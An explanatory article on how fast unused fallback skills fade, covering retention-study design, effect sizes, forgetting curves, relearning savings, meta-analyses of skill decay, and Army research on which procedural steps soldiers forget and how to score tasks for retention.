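# How fast unused skills fade and how often fallback skills must be practised

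## What skill decay is and how it is measured

Skill decay is the loss of performance on a learned task after a period without practice or use. It is a practical concern for fallback skills, which people need only when the automated system that normally does the work fails or is withdrawn. Aviation and the armed forces have had such skills for decades, and AI is now turning some medical skills into fallback skills.

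Skills used in the same job can fade at different rates, so a single retention figure may be wrong for some of them. Spacecraft crews, for example, learn emergency procedures on the ground and may never need them. In 1972, Sitterley and Berge tested people on such procedures and on steering the vehicle by hand after gaps of one to six months. Gawron describes the experiment in her review of skill-retention research in *The Doing* (2019). Without practice, performance on the procedures had dropped markedly after one month, and it dropped sharply again at four. Manual steering held up better, with fairly moderate losses until three months had passed.

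A procedural skill is the ability to carry out a sequence of actions, usually with a physical part, such as running through an emergency checklist. A cognitive skill is the ability to calculate, diagnose, plan or keep track of a situation, such as working out which emergency has arisen. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that pools several hundred studies, counts a skill as procedural only if the person has to produce a movement, so reciting the steps aloud or picking them out in a multiple-choice test does not qualify. The distinction matters in practice because a crew can get full marks in a written quiz on the checklist and still fumble the switches.

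### The retention study

In the basic study design, researchers train a group of people, test them at the end of training, leave them without practice for a while and test them again. The time between the last practice and the second test is the retention interval, and the drop in performance between the two tests is the measured decay. A test before training is also useful, because it shows how much skill people gained and could therefore lose.

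Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested 25 medical students before and after an eight-hour course spread over four weeks, and again a year later. The students had to close a slit in a thin silicone tube with 12 stitches under magnification. The median time was 28.5 minutes at the end of the course and 34.1 minutes a year later. Over that year, errors rose from 42 to 56, and a quality rating on a scale from 4 to 12 fell from 9 to 7. The loss looks smaller when compared with the gain from training. The course had cut the time by a median of 25.6 minutes, and students slowed by a median of 6.1 minutes over the following year, so they kept about 76% of their gain in speed. They kept an estimated 68% of their reduction in errors, though with so few people the plausible range is 25% to 92%.

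The drop is hard to interpret because of how the last test was run. The students had warmed up with six stitches before the end-of-course test but had no warm-up a year later, so part of the loss may be rustiness that a few minutes would cure. However, they could rewatch the teaching videos before the later test, and the researchers reminded them of the grading criteria. It was therefore not quite a cold test, which measures the first attempt after a gap, with no warm-up, coaching or warning. The missing warm-up would exaggerate the decay and the videos would hide some of it, and we cannot tell from the scores which effect was larger. All the students were also novices, whereas many people who hold a fallback skill once used it every day.

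### Turning a loss into an effect size

Minutes and error counts do not compare with each other, let alone with the scores of pilots or soldiers. Researchers therefore convert a loss into an effect size (d): a difference between two average scores, expressed in standard deviations of the scores. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. For a retention study the formula is

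$$d = \frac{\text{mean at the retention test} - \text{mean at the end of training}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

where "pooled" means that the spreads of the two tests go into one figure. A negative d is a loss.

In an invented example, trainees average 80 out of 100 on a drill at the end of training and 72 three months later, with a standard deviation of 10 both times. This gives d = (72 − 80) / 10 = −0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the trainees score below 72 at the end of training, and about half do three months later.

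Whether that is good enough depends on the standard, which is the minimum acceptable performance in a real failure. If the standard is 70, the average trainee still meets it after three months, but the share of trainees below it rises from about 16% to about 42%. If the standard is 60, the share below it rises from about 2% to about 12%. Both cases have the same d of −0.8, so choosing a drill interval from a published effect size also requires setting a standard and knowing how far above it people start.

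Pass rates answer the manager's question directly, but they don't distinguish someone who barely passed from someone close to expert level. Tatel could not use studies that reported only pass rates, because he could not work out from them how much performance had dropped.

Effect sizes can also differ because researchers divide by different measures of spread. Some divide by the spread of people's individual changes, which is often narrower than the spread of their scores because people who start ahead mostly stay ahead. Dividing by a narrower spread moves d further from zero. In Tatel's simulations, when the correlation between the two tests was 0.8, dividing by the spread of scores gave an average d of −1.07, while the conversion that uses individual changes gave −1.62.

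### The shape of the forgetting curve

Two tests give two points. Anyone setting a drill schedule needs the line between them, and usually the line beyond the last one. Two formulas are common. The exponential curve is

$$R(t) = R_0\, e^{-kt}$$

and the power curve, in a form that behaves properly at time zero, is

$$R(t) = R_0\,(1+t)^{-b}$$

Here R₀ is the score at the end of training, R(t) is the score after t months, and k and b set the speed of forgetting. On the exponential curve, a person loses the same fraction of the remaining score every month. On the power curve, that fraction shrinks over time, so most of the loss comes early.

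The table starts both curves at 100 and sets them to agree at 90 after one month (k ≈ 0.105, b ≈ 0.152).

| Months without practice | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 73 | 81 |
| 6 | 53 | 74 |
| 12 | 28 | 68 |

A study that ended at one month could not distinguish these curves, and a small study might still miss the difference at three months. After a year, the trainee scores 28 points on the exponential curve and 68 on the power curve. If the standard is 70, performance falls below it after about three and a half months on the exponential curve and about nine and a half on the power curve. The same one-month result could therefore justify a drill every three months or every nine.

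There is little evidence for choosing between the two formulas at the longer gaps that matter. Nearly half the retention intervals in Tatel's collection were a week or shorter. Tatel concluded from the pooled data that procedural skills decline along a straight line, which fits neither formula. Results also vary between single experiments. Among those that Gawron reviews, losses on simulated space missions grew in a straight line over gaps of one to four months, while people on a complex tracking task (keeping a marker on target with a control stick) showed very little loss until after the fourteenth month.

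Averaging can also mislead. Suppose half a team loses 2% of its remaining skill each month and the other half loses 18%, everyone on an exponential curve. The team average is 90 after one month, as in the table, but after twelve it is about 44 rather than 28, because the slow forgetters still have most of their skill while the fast forgetters are down to about 9. The group curve flattens although nobody's own forgetting has slowed.

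### Savings, and when quick relearning is enough

A retention test measures what a person can do immediately, but not how much practice they would need to regain their old level. Arthur (2024) treats the acquisition, loss and reacquisition of team skills as separate phenomena, a distinction taken from Schmidt and Bjork's *New Conceptualisations of Practice* (1992).

The standard measure of reacquisition is savings, which is how much less practice a person needs to relearn a skill than to learn it the first time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced it in experiments he published in 1885, with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then relearned them to the same level. If a list took 20 minutes the first time and 12 minutes the second, he had saved 8 of the 20 minutes, or 40%. His savings were about a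 third after one day and about a fifth after a month. The measure detects memory that a recall test misses, since a person who can recite nothing may still relearn the list faster than a beginner.

Relearning can show that a person has retained much more than they are aware of. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Richard Atkinson, a co-author, relearned word sequences from his own dissertation experiments 67 years later. He did not realise they were the same words, but he relearned them considerably better in the original order than in a scrambled one.

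Physical skills show savings as well. In *Nondominant hand computer mouse training and the bilateral transfer effect to the dominant hand*, eight people who had trained for six weeks to use a mouse with their weaker hand came back after a year without training. On the first day they scored well below their level at the end of the course, but they matched a level that had originally taken them an average of 12.5 days to reach. An older review that Gawron cites concluded that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. In the 1972 spacecraft experiment, one warm-up run improved performance and five runs restored proficiency.

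This is how someone can fail a cold test in the morning and pass by the afternoon. They can no longer perform the skill on demand, but they retain much of their training, and practice can build on it. For a fallback skill, the value of what they retain depends on how long the fallback is needed and how much harm a bad first attempt does. If a hospital's record system is down for four days and the staff go back to paper, a clumsy first morning is a nuisance, and most of the recovery in skill comes from savings. A doctor who has to get a breathing tube into a patient has no time to relearn. Tatel notes that a physician may meet only a couple of such patients in the first five years after residency, so the doctor will very likely have to do it cold. Some failures combine both situations, with a first hour when mistakes are dangerous and then days of routine work by hand.

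Speed is a poor sign that people have recovered a skill, even in a long outage. When Schildt and colleagues let their students repeat the task after a break of about five minutes, the median time returned to its end-of-course level. The quality rating improved but stayed reliably below its end-of-course level. Staff who are fast again on the second day of an outage may still be doing worse work than when they were in practice.

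### Where the measurements go wrong

Quick relearning also spoils many measurements of decay. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (Ackerman and Tatel, 2024) reviews faults in how researchers design, measure, analyse and interpret retention studies, and concludes that these faults have kept the field from determining how much skill people retain after disuse. The most far-reaching fault is averaging a retention score over several trials. Performance after a gap starts low and climbs fast, so the average mixes what people remembered with what they relearned during the test.

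A hypothetical trainee who finished training at 80 returns after a gap and scores 60, 70, 76, 79 and 80 on five trials. The first trial shows a loss of 20 points, but the average of the five shows a loss of only 7. With a standard deviation of 10, these losses are d = −2.0 and d = −0.7. The microsurgery students were about six minutes slower on their first attempt and almost no slower on the next, so averaging the two would have roughly halved the apparent decay. For an emergency that leaves room for one attempt, the average is the wrong measure because it understates the decay.

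Ackerman and Tatel tested this in an experiment with 150 participants, a one-month gap and four tasks: an air traffic control simulation of medium realism, a simpler air traffic control task, and two versions of a task that combines visual search with memory. Different ways of measuring and analysing the results gave biased estimates of how much skill people had lost, especially when relearning was involved. One month is short compared with the gaps that most fallback skills face, but the bias comes from the scoring, so a longer gap would not remove it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), also calls for separating retention from relearning.

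People can relearn a skill during the test meant to measure its decay, so Tatel scored only the first trial wherever the original studies reported trials one by one. This does not always work, because in a continuous task such as tracking a moving target, a person makes so many corrections that relearning can happen within the first trial.

Decay is also hard to measure because people trade speed and accuracy against each other. A nurse who returns to a procedure after a year may slow down out of caution but make no more errors than before, so a study would record decay if it timed her but not if it counted her errors. Tatel found that measured losses grew faster when the instructions did not match what was scored. He doubted that instructions could change anyone's actual skill, so a change in strategy is the likelier explanation.

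Testing people on a skill also gives them practice at it. If researchers test the same people at three months and again at six, the six-month result will tend to overstate how much skill people keep without practice. Using separate groups avoids this but requires more participants. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 novices to hold the roll and pitch of a simulated aircraft steady and then divided them into three matched groups. One group came back only at six months and another was tested at both three and six months, so that the researchers could compare people who had gone six months without practice with people who had been tested in between.

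## Estimating how fast a skill fades

A manager setting a drill interval seldom has a retention study of the task in question, so the first estimate usually comes from studies of other tasks. Three meta-analyses average the results of such studies. Their results differ on how much skill people lose in the first week and whether the loss grows steadily after that, largely because the meta-analyses pooled different kinds of skill.

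### What each meta-analysis counted

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, considered 270 articles and kept 52. A study had to include a gap in which people neither used nor practised the skill, even mentally. The team excluded studies of children and kept only tasks that matter to organisations or involve complex learning. The collection is still broad, and Tatel points out that it includes studies of people memorising nonsense syllables. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data points.

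After averaging results that came from the same people, the team had 189 data points, of which it dropped 11 as outliers. The other 178 give these averages:

| Time without practice | Data points | People | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 45 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
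| 91–180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 275 | −1.27 |
| All gaps | 178 | 8,719 | −0.95 |

The loss in the table is largest between one and two weeks, and people who had waited one to three months had lost less than people who had waited a week or less. Each row contains different people doing different tasks, so a difference between two rows may reflect the tasks rather than the length of the wait.

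Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and d, meaning that longer gaps tended to go with larger losses. They calculated it from the eight rows of the table, and it depends almost entirely on the top row, which covers 45 people. Without that row, the correlation is about −0.07. The table is good evidence that people who stop practising for a day or more lose roughly a standard deviation of skill on these tasks, but it gives little basis for choosing between a drill after one month and a drill after six. The team had hoped to fit a forgetting curve but judged the data too lopsided for the necessary statistics.

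The article's abstract gives slightly different figures, a d of −0.01 just after training and −1.4 after more than a year, and later writers often repeat these. The abstract refers to all 189 data points, so the outliers may explain the difference. The interpretation of the −1.4 in the discussion is also wrong. It is that the average person performs at less than 92% of their earlier level, which sounds mild. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 puts the average person at about the 8th percentile of scores at the end of training, meaning that about 92% of those scores were better.

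*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, Wang's 2010 dissertation, was later published with colleagues as a book chapter. It covers 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, limited to training relevant to organisations and laboratory studies meant to apply to such training. Only eight articles appear in both Wang's collection and Arthur's. The average loss was −0.38, less than half of Arthur's. People lost very little in under a day (−0.08). For longer gaps, the average losses ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 with no clear linear trend, but a regression that included several factors linked longer gaps to greater loss. Tatel notes that Wang had no data on gaps longer than 180 days, so the results can't show whether a yearly drill is enough.

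Tatel's collection is by far the largest. He started with 20,379 sources and ended with 457, which gave 1,352 effects. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman's 2025 journal article, has the same number of reports but 1,344 effects. Tatel included only studies that tested adults on a hands-on task twice, at least 24 hours apart, and reported both the average scores and their spread. Unlike Arthur, he accepted studies in which people had occasionally used the skill between tests. Because he included only hands-on tasks, the results do not cover a fallback skill such as working out a diagnosis.

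With this many studies, Tatel could treat the gap as a number of months, whereas Arthur's team had sorted gaps into bins. He fitted a straight line through the effects, a method called meta-regression, separately for accuracy (such as errors), speed, and mixed measures that combine the two. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and by 0.06 for both speed and mixed measures. He left out two studies with gaps of five and ten years, because points so far from the rest would have skewed the line.

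### Calculating a half-loss time

A monthly loss in standard deviations is hard to picture, so the 2025 article also reports how long people take to lose half of what training gave them. This half-loss time is about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed measures. Dividing half the gain by the monthly loss does not produce these numbers, because Tatel's lines do not start at zero. The line for accuracy is

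$$L(t) = 0.25 + 0.08\,t$$

where L is the size of the loss in standard deviations and t is the gap in months. The 0.25 is the intercept, the loss on the line at a gap of zero. Writing a for the intercept, b for the monthly loss and G for the gain from training, the half-loss time is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{G/2 - a}{b}$$

G is also an effect size, the difference between people's first attempts and their performance at the end of training. In Tatel's dissertation it averages 1.49 for accuracy, so half the gain is 0.745. Subtracting the intercept of 0.25 leaves 0.495, which takes 6.2 months to lose at 0.08 a month.

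| Measure | Gain from training (G) | Intercept (a) | Monthly loss (b) | Half-loss time from the formula | Half-loss time in the 2025 article | Result if the intercept is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 6.2 months | 6.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 13.4 months | 13 months | 15.8 months |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 10.9 months | 11 months | 20.6 months |

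Rounding explains much of the remaining difference. Tatel's predicted losses for longer gaps imply a monthly loss nearer 0.078 for accuracy, which changes the answer from 6.2 to about 6.4 months. The dissertation gives only ranges: six to nine months for accuracy, 12 to 15 for speed and nine to 12 for mixed measures.

The last column shows that ignoring the intercept nearly doubles the half-loss time for mixed measures. But the intercept implies an immediate loss of half a standard deviation of skill, which cannot happen. It probably reflects a quick drop in the first days that a straight line cannot follow, and may also include some rustiness on the first trial after the gap. Curves fit the accuracy data better than a straight line, but he rejected them because they implied that skill improved again at some gap lengths, which made no sense for people who were not practising.

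Half-loss time depends on both the skill and the training course. Suppose a longer course raised the gain in accuracy from 1.49 to 2.0 while the intercept and the monthly loss stayed the same. Half the gain would then be 1.0, and the half-loss time would rise from 6.2 to 9.4 months, even though people would forget at the same rate. A manager who uses the 6.5-month figure is therefore assuming an average training course.

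The estimates are imprecise. For accuracy, the 95% confidence interval of the monthly loss, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 0.06 to 0.10. With the gain and the intercept held fixed, that puts the half-loss time anywhere from five to just over eight months. For speed, the interval is 0.02 to 0.11, which puts the half-loss time anywhere from about seven months to more than three years. The calculation also treats the gain and the loss as if they were on the same scale, although Tatel divided them by different spreads. They also come from partly different sets of results, with 560 effects for the accuracy gain and 829 for the accuracy loss.

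Tatel extended the lines to the point where the whole gain from training is gone, which is at about 15 months for accuracy, 27 for speed and 30 for mixed measures. The longest gap he used to fit the lines was 24 months, so the last two figures lie beyond the data. Soon after 15 months, the accuracy line also falls below people's level before training, which is hard to believe as an average.

### Why tasks differ from the average

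The length of the gap explains only about 14% of the variation between studies for accuracy, 15% for mixed measures and 5% for speed. Tatel therefore looked for features of the tasks and studies that made the lines steeper or shallower.

The clearest difference was between real-world and laboratory tasks. People lost 0.11 standard deviations less accuracy per month on real-world tasks. This difference is bigger than the average monthly loss of 0.08, so the average probably overstates the loss on real-world tasks and understates it on laboratory ones. Other things being equal, people would take longer than 6.5 months to lose half their gain on a real-world task. People also lost less speed on real-world tasks, but that difference was small enough to be chance. They lost less accuracy on medical, military, transport and sports tasks than on laboratory tasks, with no clear differences among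 the four, so knowing which of these fields a task belongs to does not improve the estimate.

People also retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Tatel and his adviser rated each task from 1 to 3 on how many separate steps it had, how much those steps depended on order and timing, and how much conditions changed along the way. Tasks with more steps showed slower loss on both accuracy and mixed measures. The other two ratings made a reliable difference only for mixed measures. Wang had found a similar pattern, with an average loss of −0.26 on tasks with many components and −0.50 on tasks with few. Although a long procedure has more steps to forget, Tatel suggests that people put more attention and effort into learning a difficult task and so remember it longer.

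However, the real-world tasks in Tatel's collection scored higher than the laboratory tasks on all three complexity ratings, so he could not tell whether realism or complexity protects a skill. If complexity does, skill at a simple real task, such as resetting a valve, would not last well. A manager with a short, simple fallback procedure therefore cannot safely rely on the better results for real-world tasks.

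Groups that could use the skill now and then during the gap lost 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy per month. That is large next to the average monthly loss of 0.08, and it suggests that occasional practice prevents much of the loss. But the evidence is thin, because only 83 of the 829 accuracy effects came from such groups. Tatel also had to count quite different things as use, including an earlier retention test of the same people and a simulator that students could visit but did not have to, so the comparison cannot show how much use is enough. People were not randomly assigned across these studies to use the skill or leave it alone, so groups with access to practice may have differed in other ways. The benefit was about as large but less certain for mixed measures, and very small for speed.

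The largest difference in Arthur's data came from the test setting. The average loss was −0.94 when people were retested in the same place and in the same way as in training, and −2.07 when either changed. This is a concern for anyone who trains staff in a quiet classroom to handle a failure during a busy shift, but the −2.07 comes from four data points, too few for a reliable estimate of the loss.

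Even the largest collection of studies includes few long gaps. Tatel found 493 retention intervals in the studies behind his main analysis, but only 29 were longer than six months and 14 longer than a year. The 13-month half-loss time for speed is mostly extrapolated from the first weeks, since about three-quarters of the speed effects came from gaps of a month or less.

The averages may also understate the loss. In 378 of the 1,352 effects, people did better after the gap than at the end of training, and 122 of those effects came from gaps longer than a week. Relearning during the test probably explains some of them, and unreported practice others. In 16 of the 122, people got faster but made more errors, or the reverse. Publication bias may have made the loss look smaller too. For accuracy, the average loss was −0.53 in unpublished work such as dissertations and technical reports, against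 −0.35 in journals and books. Tatel suspects that a training study is easier to publish if people retain what it taught them. But loss grew faster with time in the published studies, so any publication bias would not always make the loss look smaller.

### Where Arthur and Tatel agree and disagree

Tatel tested how much the choice of tasks had mattered by redoing Arthur's analysis with the same formulas and only work published by 1998, but limiting it to hands-on skills. For gaps of six months to a year, the reanalysis gave −1.12 for accuracy, very close to Arthur's −1.03. Tatel's full data gave a similar result, with his accuracy line reaching −0.95 at nine months. The studies overlap, so these results don't confirm each other independently, but a loss of about one standard deviation between six and twelve months is the best-supported number in this literature.

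Arthur and Tatel disagree about the first week. For gaps of one to seven days, Arthur's table has a loss of −1.01, and Tatel's reanalysis has −0.13. Tatel attributes much of the difference to tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly and which he excluded. His figure is the better guide for a hands-on skill, and it means that most people can go a week without practice and lose little. For a skill made up mostly of facts to recall, Arthur's larger figure may be more accurate.

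The two also differ beyond a year, at −1.27 in Arthur and −2.51 in Tatel's reanalysis. Arthur had three data points there and Tatel seven, so neither figure is very reliable.

Accuracy appears to fade faster than speed in both Arthur's and Tatel's data. Arthur found a loss of −1.00 for accuracy and −0.32 for speed, averaged over all gaps. Tatel's lines follow the same pattern, but their confidence intervals overlap, so he could not show that accuracy declines faster. Arthur's team thought accuracy fades faster because people reach a high level of accuracy early and stop practising before they have mastered the task.

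Arthur and Wang both found that skill at mental tasks fades faster than skill at physical ones. Arthur's averages are −1.15 for mental tasks and −0.75 for physical ones. Wang found the greatest loss on tasks with moderate mental and low physical demands, and the least on tasks with strong physical and minimal mental demands. Tatel's collection has no purely mental tasks, so his half-loss times are probably too long for skills such as planning a route or reading an X-ray, but nobody can tell from these data by how much.

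The three meta-analyses disagree on whether people remember continuous (open-looped) tasks better than tasks with a fixed order and a clear end (closed-looped). Steering is open-looped, while a pre-flight check is closed-looped. Arthur found less loss on closed-looped tasks (−0.71) than on open-looped tasks (−1.04). Wang found the opposite, with −0.44 for closed-looped tasks and −0.30 for open-looped tasks. Tatel found no difference in accuracy, but on mixed measures people retained open-looped tasks better.

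Arthur's team doubted its result on continuous tasks because most of those tasks were cognitive and scored on accuracy, and both features are associated with larger skill losses. Of the 109 data points for cognitive tasks, 85 came from continuous tasks. Other comparisons in the meta-analysis could have the same problem, since the team had too few data points to examine several features at once.

### From effect size to the share of people who pass

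As the invented trainees who averaged 80 showed, the same loss can leave very different shares of people below the standard. The general calculation needs the margin, which is the distance between the average trained score and the standard in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve and their spread does not change, the share who pass after a loss L is

$$P = \Phi(m - L)$$

where m is the margin and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

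If a group's average is one standard deviation above the pass mark at the end of training, 84% of the group pass. After the average falls by 0.5 standard deviations, 69% pass. After it falls by 1.0, 50% pass, because the average person is exactly at the pass mark. On Tatel's accuracy line, these falls take about three months and a little over nine months, respectively.

The next table uses the losses in accuracy that Tatel predicts, and sets this group beside one with a wider margin.

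| Months without practice | Predicted loss (standard deviations) | Share who pass if the average starts 1 above the standard | Share who pass if the average starts 2 above the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (end of training) | 0 | 84% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 70% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 61% | 90% |
| 9 | 0.95 | 52% | 85% |
| 12 | 1.18 | 43% | 79% |

After a year, more than half of the narrow-margin group fails, compared with about a fifth of the wide-margin group.

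The same arithmetic can convert a target pass rate into a drill interval. Suppose a hospital wants at least 80% of its staff to pass at any time. If scores follow a bell curve, the average must stay at least 0.84 standard deviations above the passing standard. Staff who start at 2.0 can lose 1.16, which takes about 11 months on the accuracy line. Staff who start at 1.5 can lose 0.66, which takes about five months. Staff who start at 1.0 can lose only 0.16, which is less than the intercept, so the line gives no workable interval until they are better trained.

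The half-loss time is a poor substitute for this calculation. If a group's average starts one standard deviation above the pass mark, about 60% of the group will pass once half the gain in accuracy is gone. For mixed measures, half the gain is a bigger drop, and about 41% will pass. Neither pass rate would be acceptable in an emergency, so a drill at the half-loss time usually comes too late unless people started well above the pass mark.

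The bell curve and the constant spread are assumptions, and either can be wrong. If some people forget much faster than others, scores spread out. Suppose the average starts 2.0 standard deviations above the required standard and falls by 0.5, while the spread grows by half. Then 84% of people pass, compared with 93% in the simple calculation. Courses that train everyone until they get the task right break the bell curve, because scores pile up at the top. Some studies had no spread at the end of training, so Tatel had to use the spread from the later test to calculate an effect size. A training department that has its own scores can avoid the problem by counting how many people pass.

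### Applying the average to one job

The loss on a particular task can be far from the average. After accounting for the length of the gap, Tatel estimated that true effects for accuracy still differ between studies by a standard deviation of 0.65. At six months the line predicts a loss of 0.72. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a new study of some other task could therefore find a result between a loss of about 2.0 and a gain of about 0.55. For a group that starts one standard deviation above the passing standard, that range corresponds to a pass rate between 16% and 94%.

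Some of this range comes from how researchers ran their tests, so the tasks may differ less than it suggests. Even so, a manager who uses the table's 61% as a forecast for one job is claiming far more than the data support. The table is better for comparisons within the job, such as how much difference a wider margin makes.

The average loss still limits which practice intervals are plausible. Letting people go two years without practising a hands-on emergency procedure needs strong evidence that the procedure is exceptional, because the typical loss reaches about one standard deviation well before then. Weekly drills of a properly learned skill also need a reason, since the typical loss over a week is small. The evidence on long gaps is weak, which is a reason to start with a shorter interval when a failed first attempt could kill someone.

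It is harder to estimate how fast experienced staff lose a skill. Tatel's gains start from people's first attempts at a task, so his half-loss times describe learners who have recently finished a course. He tested whether the type of participant, their age or the amount of practice in training changed the rate of loss, and found nothing informative. Studies of newly trained people cannot tell us how fast a pilot with twenty years of manual flying experience loses the skill after automation takes it over.

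A retention study of the same task, with a realistic gap since practice, is a better guide to how fast a skill fades than the average of several hundred other studies. Such trials exist for resuscitation, and the Army has a method for scoring individual military tasks. Where nothing comparable exists, the average can determine when to hold the first cold test, and the staff's own scores should then replace the average.

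## Finding which steps people forget first

People often fail a task because they get one or two particular steps wrong. Anyone planning drills needs to know which steps those are, and an average skill loss for the whole task doesn't identify them. Armies have studied the problem for decades because, as Gawron notes, soldiers must stay prepared for tasks that some of them may never perform for real.

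*Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) summarises the studies that the US Army Research Institute ran or supported. How well soldiers retained a task depended on how difficult it was, how many steps it had, whether each step cued the next, and whether the steps seemed relevant to the job. Soldiers also forgot different tasks at different rates, a finding the report cites from a 1983 review by two members of its team, Joseph Hagman and Andrew Rose.

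### The steps that soldiers missed

The team taught about 140 artillery soldiers 22 tasks on a howitzer (a large field gun) and its equipment, until each soldier had done every task correctly. They tested 60 soldiers after two months, 90 after five and 114 after seven. To pass a task, a soldier had to get every step right within the time limit, if there was one. On most tasks, soldiers had trouble with only one or two steps.

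| Task | What soldiers often got wrong | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lining up the telescope with the barrel | Subtracting 2.3 mils (a small unit of angle) from the elevation | The correction seems arbitrary, and soldiers get no feedback |
| Reassembling the M60 machine gun | Putting the hinge pin on the right and the latch on the left | Nothing on the gun shows which side is which |
| Reassembling the breech | Setting two split rings 180 degrees apart | Soldiers can see no reason for it |
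| Placing the aiming posts | Putting the near post about 50 metres from the gun | The distance seems arbitrary |
| Choosing ammunition | Matching the right fuze to a spoken command | The fuzes carry no clue to their use |
| Setting up a field telephone | Turning a switch to its internal setting | Nothing prompts it in a long procedure |

The reasons are the researchers' interpretation of the errors and were not tested separately. But the missed steps are all ones a soldier can leave out and still carry on with the task, noticing nothing wrong. Soldiers had little trouble taking the breech apart, perhaps because a part that is still attached blocks the next step.

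Some soldiers remembered the procedure but did not understand it. A gunner's quadrant, which measures the angle of the barrel, has an arm marked in mils and a knob marked in tenths of a mil. To check it, a soldier sets one of them to zero and the other to one mil, levels the instrument, swaps the two settings and sees whether it is still level. Many soldiers set both to zero, levelled the instrument, set both to one mil and reported that a working instrument was faulty. Explaining why the two settings should agree might correct this mistake even if more practice of the same routine did not. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier study of soldiers who operated a communications network. Those who understood how the network worked were better at remembering the complex procedures for running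 it.

Long tasks are vulnerable because one missed step fails the whole task. If people get each step right with probability p, and an error on one step does not make an error on another more likely, the share who complete all n steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If p, the chance of getting each step right, is 0.97, then 86% of people complete a five-step task and 54% complete a twenty-step task. One of the artillery tasks, setting up the collimator (an optical device the crew uses as an aiming reference), has 16 steps. After five months, soldiers got 95% of those steps right, but only 49% of the soldiers passed, which is close to the 46% the formula gives.

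This may be why Tatel found that people lost less skill on tasks with more steps, while the Army researchers treated extra steps as a risk. Tatel used average scores, and a crew can remember nearly all of a long procedure and still fail it half the time.

The formula also shows why finding the weak step is useful. Suppose people get nine steps of a ten-step procedure right 99% of the time, and the tenth only 60% of the time. About 55% of them complete the procedure. If practice or a better prompt raises the tenth step to 99%, about 90% complete the procedure. Making the other nine steps perfect instead would raise the completion rate only to 60%.

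To look for weak steps before anyone forgets them, a supervisor can walk through the task with an operator and ask what would prompt each step. If the operator would have to rely on memory alone, the step is at risk, especially if the operator could skip it without noticing. A cold test that records every step gives better evidence than one that records only a pass or fail.

### Scoring a whole task

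A department with dozens of fallback tasks cannot test them all, so it needs a way to decide which to test first. Rose, Radtke and colleagues (1985) describe one method, the User's Decision Aid, in *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention*. Someone who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it and adds up the points. A lookup table then converts the total into the share of soldiers who should still be able to do the task. A low total means soldiers forget the task quickly.

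| Question | Answers and points |
|---|---|
| 1. Do soldiers use a job aid, such as a manual, a label or a memory jogger? | Yes 1, no 0 |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 |
| 3. How many steps does the task have? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more than ten 0 |
| 4. Must soldiers do the steps in a set order? | None of them 10, all of them 5, some of them 0 |
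| 5. Can soldiers tell from the task itself that they are doing it correctly? | At all steps 22, at most 19, at a few 11, at none 0 |
| 6. Is there a time limit? | None 40, fairly easy to meet 35, difficult to meet 0 |
| 7. How much thinking does the task require? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 |
| 8. How many facts, terms or rules must soldiers memorise? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more than eight 0 |
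| 9. How hard are they to remember? | Nothing to remember 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 |
| 10. How much hand skill does the task need? | None 2, a little 0, a considerable amount 16, a very great amount 3 |

The rater skips question 2 if there is no job aid, questions 3 to 5 if the aid is excellent, and questions 4 and 5 if the task has only one step.

The largest drops in points come from a tight time limit (35 points below an easy one) and from complex rather than simple thinking (25 points). A fixed order loses fewer points than a mixture of fixed and free steps. For question 3, a step must have a beginning and an end that an observer can see, so identifying a tank counts as one step even though it takes several decisions. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a diagnosis is, and the rater has to account for that difficulty in questions 7 to 9. In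 an earlier experiment by the same researchers, no infantryman could correctly name a set of vehicles two months after learning them.

The technical report gives the rule behind the lookup tables. With S as the total score and t as the number of weeks since soldiers last did the task correctly, the predicted percentage who can still do it is

$$P(t) = 100\left(\frac{S-80}{100}\right)^{t/8}$$

The formula is an exponential curve that starts at 100%, and its prediction at eight weeks is the task's total minus 80. In the manual's example, a task with a total of 140 has a prediction of 60% at eight weeks. The prediction at 16 weeks is 60% of 60%, or 36%, which matches the lookup table.

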